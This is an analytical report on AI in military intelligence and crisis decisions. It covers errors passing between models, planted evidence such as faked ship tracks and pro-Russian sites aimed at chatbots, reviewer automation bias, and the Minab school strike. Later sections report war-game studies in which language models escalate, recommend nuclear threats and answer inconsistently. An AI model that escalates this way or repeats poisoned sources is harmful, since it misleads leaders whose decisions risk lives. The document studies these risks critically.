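There is no public evidence of such a loop inside an intelligence agency, but it is easy to imagine one. On Monday, a program might draft a report that patrol boats "may" be loading missiles, which the agency then stores. On Tuesday, a second program could retrieve the draft and cite it beside a new satellite image. By Wednesday, a third program could find two reports of missiles, even though no new communications had been intercepted. Mixing types of sources, as the chatbot in the Chinese ship case did with public and classified material, can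 make the reports' shared origin even harder to notice.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an error could pass between linked models until it influences nuclear decisions, without leaders knowing that AI had shaped what they read. He presents no measurements, but the experiments make the first step, an error passing from one model to another, credible.

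### Planted evidence

An adversary who wants to start or worsen a crisis can make reports agree by planting the same lie where several observers will find it.

Tracking websites collect ships' position signals from receivers around the world. In June 2021, public tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing towards Russia's naval base in occupied Crimea, although both were in port in Odesa, Ukraine. A Danish naval analyst told Euronews (2021) that he suspected someone wanted the crews to know they were being watched.

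Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the nonprofits SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found suspected false tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* (2021) reports that he used satellite images and other data to prove that the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries were fake. One track seemed to put the American destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters. Bergman said in an interview broadcast by KENW (2021) that someone had gone to some effort to make the tracks plausible.

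The tracking services displayed the fake tracks as real. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, discussing earlier false tracks from simulated sailing races, explains that such sites pass their data on to other providers. An analyst who checked a second service might therefore have seen the same fake again and taken it for confirmation. The fakes did not affect direct radio signals between nearby ships, so a captain on the scene could check a track more reliably than an analyst far away. There is no public sign that any navy changed course because of a false track.

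Synthetic images and video have fooled people, at least briefly. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread through social media accounts that looked official, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until the authorities denied the story. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, US Special Operations Command leader Admiral Frank Bradley describes AI pranks by his own staff. He thought that people who didn't know about the pranks probably couldn't have spotted the fakes. His story suggests that a fake can look convincing, but not that a commander would act on one without other evidence.

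Even a poor forgery can succeed if nobody examines it. In October 2002, American agencies received forged documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. They already had doubts about the deal, but according to the commission they took more than six months to check whether the documents were authentic.

Websites can also target chatbots instead of human readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, publishes millions of articles but attracts few visitors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later that year found disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They thought chatbots cited the network mainly when better sources were scarce, not because it had manipulated them. The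 two groups asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap. Scarcity would still be a problem for intelligence work, because an analyst may well ask about a small port or an obscure freighter that few reliable sites mention.

Yu and colleagues also tested planted falsehoods, and in their test AI was much better at rejecting them than keyword search was. When pages with plausible but wrong facts made up two-thirds of the documents, they made up about 19% of the top ten results in a keyword search. When a language model ranked the pages instead, that share fell to about 0.1%. Even with keyword search, the model that wrote the answers almost never cited the false pages, and its accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

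### Tracing reports to a common origin

Software can also detect shared sources across reports much faster than people can. After the Curveball affair, the commission found that American agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources their finished reports relied on. A record of where each claim came from and what people or programs did to it is called *provenance*. With such a record, a program could have shown the division chief within seconds that about 100 of the 103 reports came from Curveball.

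Where no such record exists, a language model can search thousands of reports for signs of copying. If the diplomat's cable and the teenager's post both mention "three long ones under a green tarpaulin", the wording probably came from the same person. No watch officer has time to make the nearly 500,000 comparisons needed to check every pair among 1,000 reports.

The false ship tracks show that tracing data to its origin can help expose fakes. Engadget reports that all the fake positions came from receivers on shore, while satellites picked up the ships' real positions. Bergman could use such patterns to search the data for more fakes instead of waiting for someone to notice them one at a time.

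But knowing where a claim came from doesn't establish whether it is true. Yan and colleagues added three observers, which had seen none of the moves, to the groups that contained a liar. The observers often went back to the original testimony, and agreement on the wrong place fell by 90%. Agreement on the right place fell too, because the observers mostly turned false certainty into doubt. That doubt may be enough to prevent a false trigger when a commander is about to board a ship, but it could delay a warning officer facing a real attack.

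Secrecy also makes it harder to trace where a report came from. A foreign intelligence service rarely identifies its informants, so two allies can unknowingly pass on the same person's claims. Allies could agree on anonymous codes that let software recognise a shared informant without naming anyone, though some would probably refuse even that.

Shared model errors are harder to trace. If three headquarters photograph the lighthouse from different places and use the same model to identify the trucks, a list of sources will show three separate photographs but not the shared model, so the record also needs to include which model interpreted them. Tieman and Markou's measure might then help a headquarters choose a second model less likely to make the same mistakes, but they have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes the combined answer more accurate.

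## What human reviewers catch and miss

Tracing a report to its sources helps only if someone looks at the sources and can act on what they find. A human reviewer usually does this, reading either a draft before it goes out or a finished report before a commander uses it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a reviewer at a regional headquarters receives a draft that software produced from the port officer's call. It reads "Crews are loading missiles onto patrol boats". The sentence is clear and plausible, and nothing in the draft contradicts it. A reviewer who has only the English text can improve its style, but would need the recording to discover that static covers the first words.

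Besides listening to the recording, the reviewer must know that sailors on this coast call fuel hoses "long ones", or telephone someone who does. Listening and telephoning might take half an hour, and sixty other drafts may be waiting. A reviewer who finds the fault then needs the authority to hold the report. If they can only comment in the margin, someone in a hurry may delete the comment and send the report.

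Reviewers don't have time to recheck everything, so they need a reason to doubt a particular report, which is probably the hardest thing to give them. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning of five missiles because he expected an American attack to involve far more. The officials who examined the report on the Chinese ship had the authority to call off the boarding, but the public doesn't know what made them examine it. AI gives reviewers fewer reasons to doubt than a careless human writer does. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures.

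Knowing what a tool's makers tested it on can also give a reviewer a reason to doubt it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston and might not work on German or Russian towns. People don't always notice when a program does worse in a new place. All-purpose chatbots make the problem worse because users can ask them to do tasks that nobody has tested. Probasco and colleagues also worry that conversation encourages users to treat the software like a human companion.

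### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias (too much trust in a machine's output) leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on a wrong output, as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer about the ship. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A watch officer might make this error by ignoring a patrol boat because its anomaly score is low, and probably nobody would find out unless the boat attacked.

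People can also trust a program too little. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for rejecting a program's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the program is more reliable. If a program classifies an approaching aircraft as harmless, a reviewer who wrongly overrules it can create a false trigger.

Telling reviewers simply to be more suspicious would be a mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a very suspicious reviewer stops 45 of them but also stops a tenth of the 950 correct ones. Headquarters loses 95 correct reports to get rid of 45 wrong ones, and one of the lost reports may have warned of a real attack.

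Improving the software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program is right 99 times in 100, 99 of every 100 checks find no error, so most people would understandably start to skip some. An improved program can still lead to fewer errors overall, but only if the drop in its error rate more than offsets the drop in its users' attention.

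### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

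The system's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. "Rejected" may be too strong a word, because they seem to have misread correct data at least as much as they distrusted it. Evidence that a system is reliable might persuade a crew that distrusts it, but it won't help a crew that misreads the data. That crew needs a clearer display, or a colleague who has time to read the altitude again.

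The crew of USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American jet on 21 December 2024, believed that their equipment was working when it wasn't. According to Marine Corps Times, Navy investigators found that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks. It failed completely for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio also had faults, which the strike group had mostly not addressed.

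Observers on the *Gettysburg* thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two that were still flying appeared on the ship's systems as "unknown", and the ship fired a missile at each. The crew of one aircraft ejected, and the missile fired at the other passed a plane-length or two behind it. Investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Given the state of the equipment, the crew should have inferred very little from the absence of a friendly marking.

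The strike group's lawyer spotted the mistake in the same minute the firing began, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third jet but happened not to fire at it. Effective review therefore depends both on noticing an error and on how quickly the reviewer's doubt reaches someone who will give an order.

Neither ship's crew was reading an AI-written report, and they had seconds or minutes to decide, whereas the reviewer of a report may have hours. But the *Gettysburg*'s captain also lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. Having more people involved adds little protection if they all share the same wrong belief. The *Gettysburg* had spent nearly 60% of its time at sea apart from the carrier it was protecting, so its crew and the carrier's had little chance to learn each other's habits.

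### Experiments with aircraft

Accidents can't be used to measure how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the cases where trusting the machine turned out well. Experiments can cover those cases as well as the failures. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a military task, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

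The participants first identified an aircraft themselves, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing or training the adviser had supposedly had. Because participants answered before getting advice, the researchers could see what the advice changed. Someone who gives up a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one has trusted it too much, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice may have trusted it too little.

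People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

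This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by making wary analysts overconfident. But the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone, so the effect of a course is a guess.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice, since there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ at this task. Their later work with Samotin gives a reason to expect a difference. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust and distrust, and their reliance on the algorithm more closely matched its merits.

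West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The academy may admit people who are already careful. The cadets also answered nearly two years or more after the public, when far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Only 45% of the cadets the course director invited took part, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

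A typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes and earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. A tired officer who has already read dozens of reports on a wartime night shift might do much worse. Still, the result is encouraging evidence against the idea that soldiers will obey whatever is on the screen.

### Doctors working with language models

Identifying an aircraft is simpler than checking a page of analysis. Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors also have to judge plausible text against incomplete records. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions for doctors, summarises three randomised trials.

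In the earliest trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform the model alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) gave doctors the AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

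Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a more accurate result than the model would produce alone. To accept the model's good answers and reject its bad ones, the reviewer has to know which are which. In these trials, doctors may have overruled some correct answers, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

I would not conclude that intelligence agencies should remove the reviewer. A test case in a medical trial usually comes with the relevant facts written down, so the model can use nearly everything the doctor can. An intelligence analyst may know things that are in no file, such as that the truck on the pier delivers vegetables every Thursday. The trials also scored the quality of medical decisions, not how many of the model's errors the doctors caught. There appears to be no public measurement of how many model errors intelligence analysts catch. Models have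 also improved a great deal since GPT-4, so their remaining errors may be harder for a person to see.

### What seems to help

Asking a model to explain its answer can mislead reviewers instead of helping them. *AI Consilium* describes research in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. A chatbot could have explained its claim about the Chinese ship by writing that uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps. That is true, and a reviewer might find it persuasive, but it would not show that these pumps were going to such a plant.

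A link to the line of the manifest would be more useful. It would also save time, which matters because the doctors in the 2025 trial did better but worked more slowly. However, none of these experiments tested such links with intelligence reports, and reviewers may not open the links.

There is a good argument for having reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's, but the evidence for it is weaker. After reading "missiles" in the transcript of a crackling recording, a reviewer will find it hard to hear the word as anything else. In the 2026 trial, however, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as the first opinion or the second. Forming an independent view also means doing much of the work twice, so agencies could probably do it only for reports that might lead to military action.

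Training has stronger evidence behind it, though mainly from the comparison between cadets and the public. Practice with a system's actual mistakes would probably help more than a general talk on the risks of AI. Managers could also add a few false reports to the queue and later tell reviewers which ones they had missed, as airport security staff do with images of fake weapons. This would give reviewers a reason to keep looking even when real errors are rare. Managers would have to ensure that the planted reports were never passed on as real intelligence.

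### The school in Minab

All of this assumes that the reviewer can access the evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike may be the clearest recent example of a written doubt that never reached the people who needed it, though it was not a false trigger for the war, which had already begun.

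American records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

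American procedure includes an optional step, *target vetting*, in which people check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. But vetting might not have uncovered the note if the people doing it searched only the official database.

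Official findings are incomplete. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that the Pentagon had nearly finished its investigation months earlier but would not publish it before the November elections.

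A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a story for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the mission also rejected the theory that missiles meant for a neighbouring base had gone astray. In the mission's view, the Americans hit the building they had aimed at, and their failure to find out that it was a school was "beyond mere negligence".

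Estimates of the death toll have fallen since March, when Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put it at no fewer than 175. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

AI's role in the strike is unsettled. The Decoder reports that the Maven Smart System, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that the school was one of them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blamed people, not AI. Both accounts could be right, because software that ranks targets from a database can work as intended and still recommend a school if a person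 failed to correct the entry years before.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts suggested that software could compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. It could check every target on the list, and a mismatch would give the reviewer a reason to doubt the intelligence and a specific discrepancy to investigate.

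### When the number of reports grows

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody had to judge a target that quickly, because many people worked at once and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets beforehand. But former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the AI systems may have been unable to keep up.

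The systems also let far fewer people do the work, which leaves fewer people who might recognise a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven with twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff, roughly 100 times as many.

The effect on errors can be worked out from three numbers:

errors that pass = number of reports × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

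In a hypothetical example, an office adopts AI that halves its error rate but lets it produce five times as many reports with the same reviewers.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 2.5% |
| Wrong reports | 50 | 125 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 50 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 75 |

The AI is twice as accurate, yet 7.5 times as many errors get through. The reviewers may not notice, because they now catch 50 errors instead of 40 and could reasonably feel they are doing better than before. Readers may not notice either, because the share of reports they receive that are wrong has risen only from about 1% to about 1.5%.

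Reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors because they have less time for each report. With 250 hours in total, they can spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 reports but only three minutes on each of 5,000. Even if they still caught 80% of the 125 errors in the 5,000 reports, 25 would pass. To keep that number at 10, they would have to catch 92%.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the least known of these figures. An agency can count its reports and estimate how many are wrong by having specialists re-examine a random sample without time pressure. It must also record and check what reviewers let through to learn what they miss. The fall from 80% to 40% is a guess, and no experiment described here measured how fast reviewers get worse as their workload grows. If they caught 60% of errors instead, 50 would get through, still five times as many as before.

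The larger office also produces 4,875 correct reports, compared with 950 before, and some of those may reveal real threats the smaller office would have missed. Most of the 75 errors will be harmless, such as a wrong tonnage or a misspelled harbour. But reviewers tend to catch what looks wrong, so the errors they miss are likely to fit what everybody already expects.

An office could spend more time on some reports than on others. If 50 of the 5,000 reports might lead commanders to move forces, reviewers could give each of those an hour and still have about two and a half minutes for each of the others. But someone would first have to pick out the right 50, and that person might judge a report routine when a commander would not.

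## When leaders act on a false report

A false report that gets past its reviewers does military harm only if someone acts on it. Leaders rarely know for certain whether a report is true, so they have to decide how probable it must be before they act, and that threshold can be low when the threat is grave.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *c* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *m* the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Assume for simplicity that acting on a true report prevents the whole loss. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, and ignoring the report costs *p* × *m*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

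*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

| *m* compared with *c* | Act if the probability is above | False reports acted on for each true one, at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 9% | 10 |
| 50 times | 2% | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If *m* is 50 times *c*, the threshold for acting is about 2%, so leaders should act even on a report that is almost certainly false. The baker's report of glimpsing rocket launchers by the lighthouse had about a 2% chance of being true, which puts it right at the threshold. An officer who mistook three versions of the baker's story for independent reports would put the chance at 89% and act without hesitation.

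This limits what caveats can achieve. Even if an analyst writes that a ship is probably innocent and every summary keeps that caveat, a commander who fears a nuclear cargo could reasonably order a boarding. Acting on a report that turns out to be false is therefore not always a mistake. But the last column of the table shows the downside of a low threshold for boarding. Each wrong boarding also makes the next one more damaging, because foreign governments lose patience.

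Nobody can measure *c* and *m* precisely, and few leaders would try. Their estimates also depend on what they already want. Officials who favoured a wider war in 1964 presumably saw less harm in a mistaken strike than their opponents did.

### Retaliation and time

Suppose that boarding an innocent freighter does 1 unit of harm, in apologies and wasted effort, and letting a real nuclear cargo through does 50. If boarding an innocent ship also carries a 5% chance of a naval clash that would do 1,000 units of harm, *c* goes from 1 to 51 and the threshold for boarding rises from 2% to about 50%. If a clash is just as likely when the cargo is real, boarding isn't worthwhile at any probability, because on average it does at least as much harm as it prevents.

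Fear of attack can lower the threshold again, because a leader who expects an enemy's first strike to destroy the country's own forces will see waiting as very dangerous.

Leaders can often check a report before deciding. Using the original harm values of 1 for boarding an innocent ship and 50 for letting a guilty one reach port, and a 10% chance that the report is true, ignoring the report causes an average harm of 5 and boarding at once causes 0.9. Suppose a two-hour check would settle the question, but there is a 5% chance that a guilty ship would reach port in the meantime. Checking first is then the best option, with an average harm of only 0.25 (10% × 5% × 50). If the chance of losing a guilty ship were 30%, the average harm from checking would be 1.5, and boarding at once would be better. Checking is the better choice when that chance is below 18%. Sending planes ahead while others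 check, as commanders did in 2026, can keep it low.

Leaders need less evidence to take smaller steps, such as putting a frigate on alert, because these steps require few resources and commanders can reverse them. But the other side may respond with an alert of its own, which then seems to confirm the original report.

### False alarms that came to nothing

A serious objection to these concerns is that most publicly known false alarms did not escalate, because people doubted them or waited. Examples include the warning-system failures of 1979 to 1983, a Norwegian rocket launch in 1995, and a missile explosion in Poland in 2022.

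On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, its path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers had considered that even a single missile might explode at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the crews never received the message.

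How dangerous the incident was depends on whose account is right. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares the main ones. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to military commanders, for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rated the incident's danger 3 out of 10.

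Russian officials had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had embarrassed the armed forces, and the branches that ran the warning system were trying to keep control of it. But these motives don't prove that anyone staged anything. Podvig argues more convincingly that Russian procedure did not provide for a launch in response to one missile, and normally required waiting for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If so, the alarm might not have started a war even if everyone in the chain of command had believed it.

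On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish border village of Przewodów and killed two people. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president also blamed Russia, and Poland raised the readiness of some military units.

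Within hours, President Joe Biden said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray, and the Associated Press withdrew its story. The explosion was real, but the claim about who had caused it was false. Investigators had wreckage and flight data, and there was little reason to think waiting a day would leave Poland defenceless. Checking was therefore the best choice, even for someone who strongly suspected Russia.

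### The argument over Able Archer

Able Archer 83 is harder to classify because historians disagree about whether there was a false alarm. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Some Soviet forces went on alert. The United States usually matched such moves, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), but Leonard Perroots, the air force intelligence chief, advised against it.

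Perroots learned only afterwards that the alert had covered every unit of a Soviet air army and included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes a later memo in which he admitted he was unsure what he would have advised had he known. The presidential board that reviewed the episode thought officials had acted correctly, but from instinct rather than informed guidance. Complete and accurate intelligence about the alert might therefore have made things worse, because Perroots would have known that the alert was real but not the reason for it.

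In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses the archives of the Soviet Union's allies to argue that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack. The Soviet side knew the script in advance. An East German spy at NATO reported no sign of preparations for war, and Soviet officers listened to the circuits that would have carried a nuclear order. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting. Miles traces most of the opposing case to the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky.

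In *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, an exchange with an author he disputes, Jones (2017) replies that much of the evidence is still secret, including the most comprehensive British study. That is true, but Miles notes that a former member of the committee that prepared the British study said it expressed even less alarm than the American assessments. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* describes other records as proof that Soviet commanders genuinely feared a surprise nuclear strike.

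Both sides could be right, because commanders can fear they are vulnerable to a first strike without thinking one is under way. Miles has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether Soviet leaders nearly attacked during the exercise. The timing of the alert is especially hard to explain away. But he relies partly on retired officials who had little reason to admit to panic, and the main KGB archives remain closed. His evidence also can't show what would have happened if American forces had gone on alert too, which is the question Perroots asked in his memo.

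### Why a good record may mislead

Suppose historians agree that ten nuclear false alarms were serious enough to have led to war, though none did. Even if each had a 10% chance of causing a war, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten ended safely. Ten safe outcomes therefore don't rule out an unacceptably high risk.

The record is also a biased sample, because a large nuclear war might leave few historians to record it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, raises this problem of *survivorship bias* for the norm against using nuclear weapons, which may look strong only because we have never observed a crisis that broke it.

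For smaller conflicts, the bias comes from how people label events. They remember false reports that nobody acted on as false alarms, and false reports that led to violence as tragedies or causes of war. A list of false reports looks far less reassuring when it includes the second group, such as the Gulf of Tonkin and the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down on 1 September 1983 with 269 people aboard. According to Miles, a senior KGB officer said privately that the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the airliner was a spy plane and would not have fired had they known it carried passengers.

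Still, survivorship bias does not fully answer the objection. The officers who rejected false alarms had sound reasons, such as radars that detected nothing or a reported attack that made no military sense. Those reasons would have been sound whatever happened next, so they are evidence that some checks work.

The checks might not work as well in a crisis, when an attack is already more likely. Suppose a report is 20 times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it isn't. In a calm year, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the report raises the probability of an attack to only 0.2%. In a crisis, with prior odds of 1 to 100, the same report raises it to about 17%. A leader whose threshold for acting is a 2% chance of attack should ignore the report in the calm year but act on it in the crisis.

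That is sensible so far, because attacks are more likely in a crisis, but false alerts are more likely too. If the report is now only twice as likely before an attack as at other times, the correct probability of an attack is 2%, not 17%. Someone who relies on the report's peacetime record will overestimate the danger just when waiting seems most dangerous. The 1995 rocket flew when relations between Russia and the United States were fairly calm, which probably helped.

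### Does AI leave more time for doubt?

Software can speed up analysis without reducing the time available to check a report. Suppose a headquarters has five hours before a suspect ship reaches port, and people need three of them to translate the intercepts and write a report. If software does this in ten minutes, the headquarters can use the nearly three hours saved to check the report, or the commander can order the boarding that much earlier.

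Hays argues that AI could help with missile warning by giving officials clearer data, which could let more of them confer for longer. An intercontinental attack may allow only 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and a regional or submarine-launched one only a few. The 1979 false alarm gives this argument some support, since officers took less than six minutes to reject the alarm and even a small saving would have been a large share of that time. Hays also cites experts who fear that automated advice at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation, but he presents no measurements for either view.

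Shanahan is more worried about software outside the nuclear system, where AI could give leaders false confidence in what they read. In a crisis, they may have no time to ask how AI shaped a report. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. His concern about time also rests on argument rather than measurement, but the report on the Chinese ship fits it fairly well, because officials discovered the use of AI only when the operation was about to begin.

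There is more evidence so far that using AI speeds up military work than that it gives people longer to deliberate. In the war with Iran, American forces used AI to strike targets at an extraordinary rate, and the analyst in the Chinese ship case apparently replaced hours of work with one question. But Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, which could give people time to investigate discrepancies. Evidence from one war is also a poor guide to how leaders would behave before a war, when they may have more reason to wait.

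Faster intelligence can also prompt an escalation that ignorance would have prevented. If software had told Perroots about the full Soviet alert during the exercise, he might have recommended a matching alert. NATO might equally have paused the exercise or telephoned Moscow. The outcome would have depended on whether someone also explained why Soviet forces might be alarmed.

### Language models as crisis advisers

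A leader short of time might ask a language model what to do. Researchers have tested this mostly with games, beginning with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). In that study, five long-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most.

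In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether simple changes would make one small model, Mistral-7B, escalate less in the game's peaceful starting scenario. They lowered its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and separately added short instructions. Each country's actions received points, from −2 for peaceful ones to 60 for nuclear ones.

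| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions disappeared with the last instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their results show that a model's aggressiveness depends partly on how people use it. But they tested only ten games for each setting, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that advised peace talks during an invasion would score very well. An anxious official might also write an instruction that makes the model more alarming.

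The largest of the newer tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses real countries. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers gave versions of each scenario to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

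The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. More surprisingly, their answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24%, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

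The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might have produced more consistent answers, though not necessarily better ones. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models chose nuclear options in about 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. An analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might get an alarming forecast that was correct, or one that made a routine alert look like preparation for war.

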